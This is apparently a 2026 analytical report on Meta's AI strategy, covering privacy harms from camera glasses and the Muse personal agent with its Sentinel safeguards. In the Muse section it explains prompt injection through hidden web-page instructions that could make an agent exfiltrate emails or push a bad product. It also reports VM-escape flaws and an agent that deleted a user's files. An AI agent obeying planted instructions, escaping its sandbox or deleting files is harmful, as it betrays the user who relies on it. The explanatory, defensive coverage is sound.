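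The accord looks a lot like Zuckerberg's essay, and the two do not conflict on a slowdown. Nothing in the accord's four layers limits how fast a lab may advance, and each company hires its own auditor and runs its own controls. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), which is close to the balance of power Zuckerberg described in August. Zuckerberg had also already called for more outside evaluation and for board oversight across the industry.

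It fits less well with his post of 15 September, which presented safety as something each lab could manage alone. By these accounts, two weeks later he was drafting a document that asked five other companies to make the same promises as Meta. If incentives were enough, a joint pledge would add little. He could reply that the pledge mainly reassures the public, and at the White House he stressed the need for public confidence. But common standards and shared deadlines are a mild form of coordination, and Amodei's second step also includes common standards.

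Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He now wants legislation to add what the accord lacks, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations". If Congress takes up the speed limits, Zuckerberg will have to choose between his pledge to cooperate on safety and his opposition to a common pace, a choice the accord has so far let him avoid.

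## The privacy case against camera glasses

Zuckerberg expects customers to keep AI companies honest. Camera glasses also affect people who never bought a pair, and the privacy case against the glasses is mostly about these bystanders. Put together, the critics' argument runs like this:

1. The glasses look like ordinary glasses, so people nearby often can't tell that there is a camera or that it is on.
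2. Someone who doesn't know about the filming can't agree to it or object.
3. If the wearer posts the video, the person in it can't undo that. A platform may delete it, but thousands of people may already have watched it.
4. Meta may receive some of the pictures as well, and a bystander has no account or privacy settings with which to stop it.

Camera glasses can harm privacy in three separate ways: a wearer can film someone covertly, Meta can use what the camera captures, and software can identify a stranger by their face. There is plenty of evidence of covert filming, and good evidence that Meta's contractors have looked at private footage. People who fear identification are mostly worried about what Meta might release next, though Meta has given them reasons to worry.

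### Covert filming

On 21 August 2026, CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* quoted the woman as saying, "I had no say." Her complaint would hold even if she was doing nothing private at the time.

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes a common type of social media video in which a man approaches a woman in a shop, on a beach or in an airport lounge and flirts with her. He films her at close range from his own point of view, often without her knowledge. The firm cites a BBC investigation from January that found dozens of male influencers on TikTok and Instagram using Ray-Ban Meta glasses to make such videos. One of the women, Dilara, was 21 and on her lunch break when a man started talking to her. His video got 1.3 million views on TikTok.

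Someone who posts a video of another person can also use it as leverage over them. *New fear* (Stahie, 2026) describes another case the BBC investigated, in which a woman in London said a man had secretly filmed her with smart glasses and posted the footage, then asked for money when she wanted it removed. The video had about 40,000 views before platforms began to take it down, and the police opened an investigation.

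Police and prosecutors in France, Spain, South Korea, Japan and the United States have opened cases against men accused of secretly filming women and girls with Meta's glasses, according to YAC News' *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (2026). YAC News is a small outlet, but the cases resemble what the BBC found. Researchers quoted in the University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026) warn that wearable cameras could create new harms that fall mainly on women.

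Some wearers use the glasses for news reporting. Columbia Journalism Review's *Always On* (2026) follows Jonathan Choe, a news influencer, as he reports on alleged voter fraud in California. On the way into Skid Row, the centre of Los Angeles's homeless population, he switched from a phone and a drone to Ray-Ban Meta sunglasses so that he could record without people noticing. Journalists have long used hidden cameras, sometimes with good reason, but the people he filmed had no more say in being filmed than Dilara did.

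None of these reports shows how common covert filming is. Meta sold more than 7 million pairs of co-branded glasses in 2025, according to Engadget's *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*. Most owners have probably never used them this way, but the known cases are surely an undercount, because people who never notice the camera or see the video can't report being filmed.

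### Don't phones do the same thing?

Defenders of the glasses reply that everybody already carries a camera. In *Privacy, built in every pair*, Meta advises wearers not to film anything with their glasses that they wouldn't film with their phone.

Some critics concede part of this. Doczi, writing for the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, accepts that people can angle a phone discreetly and that tiny spy cameras have existed for years, but she objects that Meta is making covert filming normal. Her objection seems right, though limited. Someone who wants a spy camera has to go looking for one, while Meta's glasses are on sale at ordinary opticians, and their owners have harmless reasons to wear them all day.

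The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argues that people can notice when someone takes out a phone and points it at them, but glasses are already pointing at whoever the wearer is looking at. EFF notes that reviewers keep reporting that their friends didn't spot the cameras. Glasses are also much easier to leave recording. A wearer who films all day might accidentally capture a stranger's password in a coffee shop or bank details in the queue for a cash machine.

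Meta (2026) replies that its glasses, unlike phones, have a recording light. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, reports that some people don't know what the blinking means or can't see it well in daylight. The comparison with phones therefore depends largely on whether a small light is as noticeable as someone holding up a phone.

Another defence is that filming in public is often legal, and EFF agrees. Requiring consent from everyone in the picture would also rule out most holiday videos and much useful filming, such as a witness recording a crime. Thorin Klosowski of EFF told Fortune (2026) that what people expect in public doesn't match their worries about privacy.

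Dilara could expect people in the street to see her on her lunch break, but she could hardly have expected an audience of 1.3 million. The case for consent is much stronger when a wearer singles out one person, films her up close and publishes the result than when a passer-by appears in the background of someone's holiday video. Even if the person being filmed notices the camera, EFF points out, she has to ask a stranger to stop, which can easily turn into a confrontation.

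### What Meta receives

Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*, published on 7 August 2026, reports Meta's claim that it doesn't see everything its glasses record. What the company receives depends on what the wearer does.

| What the wearer does | What Meta keeps | What Meta says it does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a photo or video for their own gallery | Nothing, unless the wearer shares it | No advertising or AI training |
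| Does the same with "cloud media" switched on | A copy on its servers for 30 days | No advertising or AI training |
| Asks the assistant about something in view | The photo the glasses take to answer the question | Contractors may review and label it to train AI |
| Speaks to the assistant | A recording and a transcript | Software and human reviewers process them to improve the assistant |
| Sets off the assistant by accident | A snippet of audio | Deletes it within 90 days of spotting the mistake |

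The row about asking the assistant matters most for bystanders. Suppose a wearer asks the assistant to identify a tree in a park, and a family is sitting under it. The glasses take a photo that doesn't appear in the wearer's gallery, but Meta stores it and a contractor may look at it. Meta says it automatically blurs faces and number plates in these images, but EFF says the face blurring isn't always reliable.

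EFF also wrote in March that footage goes to Meta whenever the wearer uses an AI feature, and it counts the spoken command to start recording as one. A Meta spokesperson told Engadget that photos and videos stay on the user's device unless the user chooses to share them. The two accounts seem to conflict over videos started by voice. Neither article reports a test of what the glasses transmit, which would be needed to settle the matter.

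Wearers have limited control over their data. Owners in the European Union can stop Meta from storing their voice recordings. Americans used to have that option, but now they can only delete the recordings afterwards. EFF advises people to turn off the glasses' setting for sharing "Additional Data", but Meta says on its help page that the setting doesn't cover photos and videos, so turning it off won't necessarily keep them away from reviewers.

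### The people who look at the footage

In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* published interviews with workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Kenya that labelled data for Meta. The workers said they had reviewed footage that showed people changing clothes, using the toilet and having sex, as well as financial information. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted one worker who doubted that the people in the videos knew about the camera, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

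Meta doesn't dispute that people review some of this material. It told the BBC that the practice followed its terms of use, under which review of a person's interactions with its AI may be "automated or manual (human)". It also told Engadget that it filters the data first to protect people's privacy. The workers' description of what got through the filter is specific enough to take seriously. Reports differ on how much choice the wearers had. Fortune said the footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training, while Engadget says review can follow whenever a wearer asks the assistant to look at something.

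Some of the people in those videos may have been the wearers, who had at least accepted Meta's terms, but a partner undressing in the same room or a visitor whose bank card was on the table had not agreed to anything. Even a recording light that worked perfectly would not solve this problem, because it shows only that the camera is on, not who will see the footage.

The glasses' most valuable use depends on this same flow of pictures. The Irish Times (2026), in an otherwise scornful opinion piece, grants that blind and visually impaired people may benefit from an AI that describes their surroundings aloud. Meta has promoted the glasses heavily for this purpose. Engadget points out that people who rely on the camera in this way send Meta more pictures than someone who only listens to music. It suggests not using the AI on documents with personal details, which is sensible advice for most people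 but hard to follow for someone who can't read their own post.

The Irish Times adds that most buyers don't need such help. This is a fair reply to anyone who cites blind people to defend every pair Meta sells. But a blanket ban would take the most from the people with the best reason to wear the glasses, so the newspaper's point is a better argument for restrictions with an exemption for them than for a ban on sales.

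### NameTag and the fear of face recognition

A covert video does more damage if the viewer can find out who is in it. Someone who learns a stranger's name can often look up where she works and who her family are. EFF says that adding face recognition to smart glasses "would obliterate the privacy of everyone".

In early June 2026, *WIRED* found code for a face recognition feature called NameTag in the phone app for Meta's glasses. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the app was on 50 million phones and that Meta had said the software "does not exist". EFF describes models and databases for detecting faces, turning them into biometric signatures (numerical descriptions that a computer can compare) and storing them. Other code would have shown the wearer a "Person recognized" alert.

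Meta removed nearly all of this in an update on 5 June, less than 48 hours after the news broke. Later that month, according to MacRumors' *Meta Launches Its Own $299 Smart Glasses Ahead of Apple's Debut* (2026), Meta said it had explored tools for identifying people the wearer knows but had not begun actively developing the feature while it worked through privacy and societal concerns.

Meta never released NameTag, so its code is not evidence that wearers were identifying strangers. But it is hard to believe that Meta was merely exploring the feature when the code was already on tens of millions of phones. Restricting NameTag to people the wearer knows wouldn't fully protect strangers. To recognize a friend in a crowded café, the software also has to examine strangers' faces to rule them out.

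EFF also quotes an internal Meta paper from 2025 that proposed launching face recognition "during a dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to attack it would be busy with other concerns. EFF therefore doesn't take the deletion as a sign that Meta has changed its mind. It notes that Meta had used face recognition before and stopped only under legal pressure. The 2025 paper is the best reason to doubt Meta here, because it proposed using timing to avoid public objections.

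### Glasses that never stop watching

In July, the *Financial Times* reported that Meta was testing prototype "super-sensing" glasses. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the report, the glasses would record audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds. The wearer could later ask the AI about something they had seen or heard, such as where they had left their keys. Neither Meta nor the wearer would have access to the raw recordings.

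Executives had discussed leaving the recording light off while the glasses did this. SiliconANGLE traces the likely reasoning to a Meta policy paper from the year before, which argued that people would stop noticing a light that blinked all the time, so it would no longer warn them when someone took an ordinary photo or video. The reasoning is plausible, but it counts against the product. If a light can't warn people about a camera that is always working, bystanders need some other warning, and none of these reports mentions one.

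Withholding the raw recordings from the wearer would make it harder to post an embarrassing video, which would help with the harm Dilara suffered. But it would do nothing about consent, because everyone who came near the wearer would still become part of a searchable memory, whether or not the wearer had any interest in them. Meta currently promises that its glasses record only when the wearer deliberately starts them, and super-sensing would end that promise for anyone who turned it on.

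These were prototypes, and the plans could change. Meta doesn't comment on internal prototypes, but it told Fortune that it builds privacy into new technology "from the ground up". It pointed to its Aria research glasses, which it says help people without capturing photos and videos the way a traditional camera does. The report appeared the same week Meta announced a fix for tampering with the recording light. Mark McCreary, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, welcomed the fix but said a cynic might see it as a distraction.

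### Where the glasses are banned

Courts were among the first to restrict camera glasses. In March 2026, Philadelphia's courts announced a ban in all their buildings, which applies even to glasses with prescription lenses. It took effect on March 30. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the ban is meant to protect witnesses and jurors from intimidation.

New York went further on 20 July, when it became the first US state to ban smart glasses from all its courts. It has 1,240 of them, according to *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026). The memo *Prohibition Against Smart Glasses in Court Facilities* (Barry, 2026) bans any eyewear or headwear that can record video or audio, for lawyers and court employees as well as the public. Visitors must hand over their smart glasses at the entrance, and those who need prescription lenses should bring an ordinary pair. The memo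 makes no exception for blind visitors who use the glasses to find their way around.

Private venues have followed with their own bans. The British pub chain Wetherspoons had one by 21 August, and TechRadar's *Forget Wetherspoons* reported others at UK restaurants, theatres, private clubs and courtrooms. Some activists wanted to stop sales altogether, and others had hacked billboards in London. In the United States, Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026) reports bans at schools, restaurants and entertainment venues, and says the hacker conference DEF CON banned smart glasses with no exceptions.

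A courthouse can enforce a ban on camera glasses because guards already check people at the door. Pubs don't usually have such checks, and their staff struggle as much as anyone to tell these glasses from normal ones. A pub's ban also doesn't cover the pavement outside, and many of the known videos begin on pavements. TechRadar calls the bans a patchwork that won't fix the problem. They do at least let staff ask a wearer to leave, so an uneasy customer doesn't have to confront a stranger alone.

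### Lawsuits and investigations

In the United States, the main lawsuits are about human review. *Levian v Meta and Luxottica complaint* (2026), filed on 13 March, argues that deceptive marketing hid that using the AI features could expose intimate moments to reviewers abroad. Another suit, filed in a California federal court that month, challenges Meta's slogan "designed for privacy, controlled by you". According to *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026), the lawyers in that case added people on 31 August who had never bought or worn the glasses. The lawyers argue in their amended complaint that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed has not agreed to let people overseas inspect the recording. Meta told Fortune that it disagreed with the allegations and would fight them.

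Meta faced more suits around the time of Connect. The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026) reported on 19 September that more than 70 people had sued, claiming that workers had seen sensitive images of them. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) described similar claims two days later. The morning after the keynote, *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026) covered a 230-page class action. The plaintiffs rely on wiretap law, which restricts the recording of private conversations, and also argue that the glasses are a defective product. The defect claim could matter more to Meta, because rewriting terms of use is much easier than redesigning millions of glasses.

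The bystanders' claims directly test Zuckerberg's argument that legal liability makes companies careful. It is uncertain whether American privacy law gives bystanders a good case, and Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* presents this as the open question in the consolidated litigation. If the courts decide it doesn't, Meta will have much less reason to worry about people who aren't its customers.

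In August, HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse, filed a criminal complaint against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several eyewear shops. Its *Big Brother is watching* (2026) argues that selling a working camera that looks like an ordinary pair of glasses is a crime in Germany, and calls for a ban on sales of one model, the second-generation Wayfarer.

On 24 November, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations announced that it had sued EssilorLuxottica in a Berlin court and planned a similar suit against Meta, according to Geo News' *Meta, Ray-Ban face lawsuit in Germany over smart glasses* (2026). The federation says sellers don't adequately warn buyers that using the glasses could break the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Its head, Ramona Pop, also said that a "tiny white blinking light" was not enough to show people in public that someone was filming them. Unlike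 the American suits, the claim about warnings implies that customers who use the glasses as advertised could themselves be breaking the law, which is awkward for Meta.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton has opened an investigation into whether the glasses could expose people's private data, recordings and facial geometry. Meta responded that his claims didn't reflect the full scope of its privacy policies, according to CBS News' *Paxton targets Meta’s smart glasses in new privacy inquiry*.

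### What the backlash has done to wearers

For its July article on the backlash, Engadget interviewed five people who had once been enthusiastic about the glasses, most of them creators, photographers or video producers. Danielle, a travel host in Florida, stopped wearing hers after reading about the contractors and then about men who filmed themselves harassing women. She now calls them "a fancy paper weight". Christian Eisenbarth, a videographer in Los Angeles, had never worn his outside the house because he feared people would think he was a creep.

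The others made smaller changes. Martino Wong sometimes folds his glasses and hangs them on his shirt in crowded places to show that he isn't using them. Will Kujawa was thinking of buying a pair with prescription lenses for his video shoots, but planned to carry ordinary glasses as well. A photographer named Jeremy still used his, mainly for music and family videos, but had turned off cloud uploads.

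Five interviews can't show how many of Meta's millions of customers feel the same way. None of the five had faced an unpleasant comment in person, so they changed their behaviour because of what they had read online. All of them believed that they had used the glasses responsibly. This kind of social pressure is unlikely to deter a man who films women for views, because he has already shown that he doesn't care what strangers think of him.

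## Whether people can trust Muse to act for them

Muse mainly puts its own users at risk, rather than bystanders as camera glasses do, because users have to give it access to things like an inbox, a calendar or a bank account before it can do much. Meta has designed the agent more carefully than the company's reputation might suggest, and letting Muse book a restaurant table seems reasonable. Also giving it access to a bank account is much harder to justify, partly because the security is so new and partly because Meta plans to earn money from what people buy through it.

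### How Muse works

When Muse launched, it ran on Muse Spark 1.3, a version of Meta's model released six days earlier. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang called the model "very competitive with frontier models". Sheasha writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that Meta trained the model for the skills an agent needs most, such as using unfamiliar tools and following instructions through a long job.

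Each user gets their own virtual machine, a walled-off part of a server in Meta's cloud that behaves like a separate computer. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* says Muse has a browser, a file system and a terminal for typed commands. It can therefore fill in forms on websites and build small tools such as a spending tracker.

Connectors link Muse to other services. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) lists email, calendar, finance, health and home accounts among those Muse can use. Meta wrote the first set of connectors with the companies that run the services. Muse can also write its own connectors for services that allow access by outside programs.

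Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and contacts them when something changes or when it needs permission. MBI Deep Dives' *First Impression of Muse* describes a job that Muse did overnight, with the results in the app the next morning.

Muse also remembers details that someone has mentioned only once. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of a dinner party, where Muse suggests a menu and recalls the guests' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. Only the host can tell Muse to forget those restrictions, and the guests may not know that Meta's agent has stored them.

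A second program called Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine, outside the part where Muse works. Any email or purchase Muse proposes has to go through Sentinel, which allows it, blocks it or asks the user. The marketing news site PPC Land calls this "an unusual thing to ship in a consumer product". The machine also keeps passwords in its protected part, so Muse can use a login without seeing the password and can't be tricked into repeating it.

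The basic service is free, and heavier users pay $20 or $100 a month. Only adults can have a Muse.

### A dinner booking from start to finish

The restaurant booking service OpenTable is one of the accounts that people can link, according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*. Suppose a user called Anna wants to take three friends to dinner. Meta's descriptions of the system suggest that the booking would go roughly like this:

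1. Anna connects her calendar and her OpenTable account. She lets Muse read the calendar but not change it.
2. She writes, "Book dinner for four on Friday, somewhere near the office." Muse sends her message, with whatever context it needs, from her virtual machine to the Muse Spark model, which works out a plan.
3. Muse reads her appointments for Friday. Sentinel lets this through because Anna has already allowed it. Muse may also remember that one of the friends is vegetarian.
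4. Muse searches OpenTable for a free table and perhaps reads menus on the restaurants' own websites.
5. Muse proposes a table at 7.30. Sentinel compares the booking with Anna's permissions and asks her to approve it if they don't cover it.
6. If the restaurant wants a deposit, Anna approves the payment. Link, a payment service from the company Stripe, can then create a card number that works only once, so the restaurant never gets her real one.
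7. Muse drafts an email to the friends, and Anna approves it before it goes out. Afterwards she can look up everything Muse did in a log.

Meta names emails and purchases as actions that need approval, but it is less clear whether a free booking does. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks with permission the user has already given, and that the user can limit this permission to one task, one service or a period of time. Muse might therefore book Anna a table before she has seen the restaurant's name. That is convenient if she trusts Muse's choices, and she can usually cancel a booking for free.

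Anna could fare worse if Muse booked the same dinner through Resy, a competing booking service. Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, so she could lose hers even if Muse did exactly what she asked.

### What Connect added

At Connect, Meta gave Muse live video chat, real-time voice conversations with a choice of voices, and a separate email address for each agent. It also announced a more customisable character, a new model, the ability to control a Mac, and connectors for Spotify and Ticketmaster. Fried lists Walmart, Best Buy, Gap, Sephora and Wayfair among the new retail partners, and says Amazon has decided not to allow Muse.

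Letting Muse control a Mac probably increases the risk most. When Muse works in its cloud computer, a mistake can affect only the files there and the accounts its user has connected. When it controls a Mac, a mistake could affect the files stored on it, which may include years of family photos and work.

Meta also plans to bring Muse to its glasses and to VR. In *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*, Shanklin (2026) imagines someone booking a flight while jogging. This would be handy, but a jogger who hears the flight details read aloud is less likely to notice a wrong date than someone looking at a screen. Meta will need to make spoken approvals reliable, or require people to approve expensive purchases on their phones.

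Since the American launch, Muse has reached Canada, the UK and, on 7 December, the European Union. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggests that Europeans could use it to book a ski weekend in the French Alps. The handheld Muse Charm has also gone on sale, while owners of the glasses are still waiting. According to a headline in Shopifreaks' *Meta News & Updates*, Meta and the software company Sierra have launched a Personal Agent Protocol with Walmart, Shopify and Stripe to set rules for agents that shop for people. If more shops accept those rules, fewer Muse users will end up in Anna's position on Resy.

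### Muse and OpenClaw

The open-source agent OpenClaw is an obvious forerunner of Muse. *Meta Plans Personalized Agentic AI Assistants for Users*, a Reuters report from before the launch, describes OpenClaw as a project supported by OpenAI that connects many hardware and software tools and needs much less human intervention than a chatbot. The Reuters report also cites a story in The Information that Meta was training an agent called "Hatch", inspired by OpenClaw. Meta still uses the name Hatch for Muse in its code.

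People usually run OpenClaw on a computer they control, and they decide which model it uses and what it may access. This suits people with technical skill, who can inspect the agent. No company has to hold their files, but they have to handle their own security. With Muse, Meta runs the computer, writes the connectors and supplies Sentinel, so users need no technical skill but have to trust Meta.

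OpenClaw's best-known accident happened to Summer Yue of Meta. According to Axios, she wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Muse's separate computer should prevent such an accident, at least for people who don't let Muse control their Macs, but it would not by itself protect emails in an account that Muse has permission to change.

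Muse is also more open than people might expect. eesel's *What is Meta Muse?* (2026), a post by a company that sells its own AI agents, quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who is "not a fan of Meta in any way" but found that he could open the agent's instruction files in the app. He thought it was easier to see how Muse worked than how Claude or ChatGPT did. Reading those files is useful, but it doesn't let him check what happens on the rest of Meta's servers.

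### Instructions hidden in web pages

The hardest security problem for any such agent is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for an AI in material it will read. A language model receives its user's request and the text of a web page as one long piece of text, and it can't always distinguish the user's instructions from any in the page. In Anna's case, a restaurant's website might contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for AI agents to find the customer's recent emails and send them to a stranger, and her agent might follow it.

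The programmer Simon Willison calls the conditions for this kind of theft the "lethal trifecta": the agent can read private data, read text from people nobody has vetted, and send information out. Muse needs all three abilities just to arrange Anna's dinner.

Meta has a guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, that is based partly on Willison's idea. Roughly, an agent may have two of these abilities without supervision, but a person should supervise one that has all of them. By Meta's own standard, then, Muse is acceptable only if its supervision works.

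Sheasha writes that Meta designed the system "to assume the agent may be under attack". Meta trained the model to recognise hidden instructions. Separate programs look for these instructions too, and they run in a part of the machine where Muse can't switch them off. According to eesel, Sentinel also tracks whether a request has touched private data. If it has, Sentinel no longer approves it automatically. The user has to approve it in a prompt outside the chat, which a hijacked Muse can't answer.

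This should make it hard to steal Anna's emails. It helps much less if the hidden text only gets Muse to recommend a mediocre restaurant as the best in town. Anna would then be asked to approve an ordinary booking, and nothing in the request would lead her or Sentinel to refuse it. A dishonest shop could use the same trick to sell her a bad pair of headphones.

Meta offers up to $130,000 to anyone who reports a successful prompt injection that affects a single user, and up to $300,000 for the most serious flaws. The rewards suggest that Meta expects people to find weaknesses. They are also a good sign, because they give skilled people a reason to report a weakness to Meta instead of exploiting it.

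Sheasha says Muse "can and will still make mistakes". He expects the safety systems to make them much rarer and less harmful, but this is a forecast by the people who built it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* doesn't test that forecast, because it covers the first Muse Spark model as used in the Meta AI assistant. It examines chemical, biological and cyber risks and loss of human control, and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. A model could pass those tests and still make ordinary mistakes, such as booking Anna's table for the wrong Friday.

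### Whether people read what they approve

Asking for permission protects people only if they read the question. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 93% of its requests, according to a figure cited by the consumer technology site Techlicious. Most of those requests were probably fine, so the high approval rate doesn't mean the users were careless. But people who approve nearly every request can easily stop paying attention, and may then approve one they should have refused.

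Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start approving by reflex, which is why Muse asks for approval only before more sensitive actions. This seems the right compromise, but it requires Sentinel to be good at telling which actions are sensitive.

The log of past actions helps with mistakes that people can undo. Anna can delete a wrong calendar entry, and Link offers free returns on eligible purchases, but she can't take back an email that Muse has sent to her boss.

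### The rush before launch

The last weeks before Muse launched were less orderly than Zuckerberg's account suggests. He has cited Muse as proof that a lab will delay a product for safety without being forced to.

*Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers found several flaws that could have let a Muse agent break out of its virtual machine. At least one could have given an ordinary user access to sensitive internal databases at Meta. The problem was serious enough to reach Zuckerberg, and security teams worked nights and weekends on it. Meta executives wrote in an internal post that the push began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". So some of the work seems to have continued after people started connecting their accounts.

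An anonymous source at Meta told Koebler that the company was rushing out "half-baked protections" and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. This is one person's account of what colleagues believed, but the evidence for the flaws is stronger because Koebler also saw internal posts and security documents. He says a late security push is not unusual before a big launch, but that outside researchers have since found several other problems. Meta's spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private".

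Zuckerberg's and Koebler's accounts could both be true if Meta held Muse back for months and then rushed the final repairs. The Information had reported that Meta wanted to finish internal testing by the end of June, so a September launch fits the claim of a delay, although software is often late for other reasons. According to another Shopifreaks headline, Zuckerberg pushed to release Muse despite safety concerns after an agent from the startup Instinct became popular. A headline is weak evidence, but if it is right, competition made Meta hurry, which is what supporters of a slowdown fear.

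Koebler describes what an attacker could have done and does not report an actual theft. But most of Meta's other promises depend on the virtual machine keeping Muse contained. If Muse can get out, one user's agent may be able to reach another user's private data.

### What testers found

In *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help*, a tester for the payments news site PYMNTS asked Muse to reorder six rolls of toilet paper on Amazon, order a pizza from Domino's and book a table through Resy. Muse struggled with all three tasks. PYMNTS attributed this to the setup rather than the AI's reasoning. For example, Muse needed the tester's Amazon login before it could see past orders, and Gmail and Calendar each needed a separate authorisation.

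This was a tiny test, and Amazon and Resy are both hostile to agents like Muse. But it does show that the safety design slows people down. Anna has to set up each permission that protects her before she gets her dinner, and many people could order a pizza themselves in that time.

The Verge's reviewer had better results. AInauten's *Meta’s Muse AI works and creeps me out*, a summary of that review, says shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked, but the reviewer was uneasy about how much personal information the assistant had gathered. A useful agent will tend to have this effect because it needs to know a lot about the person it works for.

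One of the more convincing stories comes from a Hacker News user whom eesel quotes. After the airline SAS mishandled one of his bookings, Muse searched the airline's emails and found the ones confirming that SAS had reimbursed his food costs. He said he would never have found time to do this himself. Searching an inbox is a good use of Muse because the agent doesn't have to spend money or send anything, and the user can check the answer by opening the email.

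### What Meta does with the data

Meta says Muse doesn't share people's conversations, or the data in their virtual machines, with Meta's advertising systems. Muse carries no ads. But Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to train its AI models unless they opt out, and most users probably won't, because most people never change default settings.

Meta's rules also forbid the company to look at what is in a user's Muse, but a Meta engineering executive has acknowledged that it technically could. Meta plans to fix this with the Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. It promised this for later in 2026. Zuckerberg was still describing it as a future product in late October, and until it is released, users have to trust Meta to follow its own rules.

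Many people don't want to trust Muse to act for them. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* notes, alongside the promise about ads, that Meta built the world's largest behavioural advertising business. One Hacker News commenter wondered how long it would be before the sentence about ad systems "quietly disappears from the site". Techlicious reviews Meta's record with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had told people their information was private and then repeatedly let others see it. The FTC fined it $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement, and in 2023 accused it of breaking the privacy order again. None of these cases involved Muse, but they are a good reason to want encryption as well as a promise.

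Meta's commission on purchases may be a bigger conflict of interest than advertising. On an investor call in October, Zuckerberg said Meta would keep Muse free for most people and take a percentage of the purchases they make through it, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, a Ukrainian report. He said Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger together bring in a few hundred dollars a year per user, and that he expects Muse to bring in more. Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, also reports that forecast.

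Suppose Anna asks Muse for the best running shoes under $100, and one shop pays Meta a commission while another pays nothing. Meta would earn more if Muse recommended the first shop. Anna can recognise an advertisement and be sceptical of it, but a recommendation from her own agent looks like advice. This concern is about Meta's incentives, and is not a claim that Muse favours such shops now. Meta could reduce the concern by showing the commission next to the price on the approval screen.

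The customer pressure that Zuckerberg relies on would do little here, because Anna would notice if the shoes didn't fit, but she wouldn't notice that a better pair had been on sale at a shop that paid Meta nothing.

### How many people use it

The published figures for Muse's popularity differ widely because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 500,000 | People using Muse in its first week, by The Information's account |
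| "Millions" | Zuckerberg's loose description of how many people use Muse |
| Over 3 million | People who give Muse at least one prompt a week |
| Over 4 million | People who use Muse in some way at least once a week |
| Over 10 million | People in the US and Canada who had set up an account by late October |
| About 25% | Share of the people who created a Muse who now use it daily |

The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports the two weekly figures from internal data seen some weeks after the launch. The difference between them is presumably people who open the app or read its suggestions without asking for anything. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports the number of accounts, which includes everyone who tried Muse once and gave up. The daily share comes from Zuckerberg. If it applies to all ten million accounts, about 2.5 million people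 use Muse every day, which would be a lot for an agent that was six weeks old.

Some people trust Muse to spend substantial sums. According to Сизов, Zuckerberg said that more than a quarter of the active users who had bought things through Muse spent over $200 per purchase on average. He also said that Plaid, which connects apps to people's bank accounts, had told Meta it had never seen such activity on any other service.

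Zuckerberg takes the number of people connecting their email and calendars as a sign that they trust Muse's security. They probably do, or at least they don't worry about it much. But few of them can judge whether a virtual machine is secure. After a week with Muse, Anna will know whether it books the right restaurants, but she would probably learn about a security flaw that exposed her data only after somebody had exploited it.

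## Whether the Muse Charm does anything a phone cannot

Muse is a free app on iPhones and Android phones, and so far the $299 Muse Charm adds only modest conveniences for most people. It starts listening at the press of a button, and it works when its owner has left their phone at home. Meta probably gains more from the device than its buyers do, because it has wanted for years to sell something that doesn't depend on an iPhone.

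### From the stage to the shop

Zuckerberg presented the Charm near the end of the keynote, in what MacRumors' *Meta Did a 'One More Thing' and It's an AI Tamagotchi* (2026) called his "one more thing" moment, a phrase Steve Jobs made famous at Apple. It was a puck about the size of an Apple Watch, with an animated character like a Tamagotchi, a 1990s virtual pet. Meta had only a few prototypes at that point and announced no price. On 19 November, Campbell's *Meta's Muse Charm will reportedly cost $300* (2026) relayed a report that it would come with free 5G from Verizon and cost $300, which was within a dollar of the actual price.

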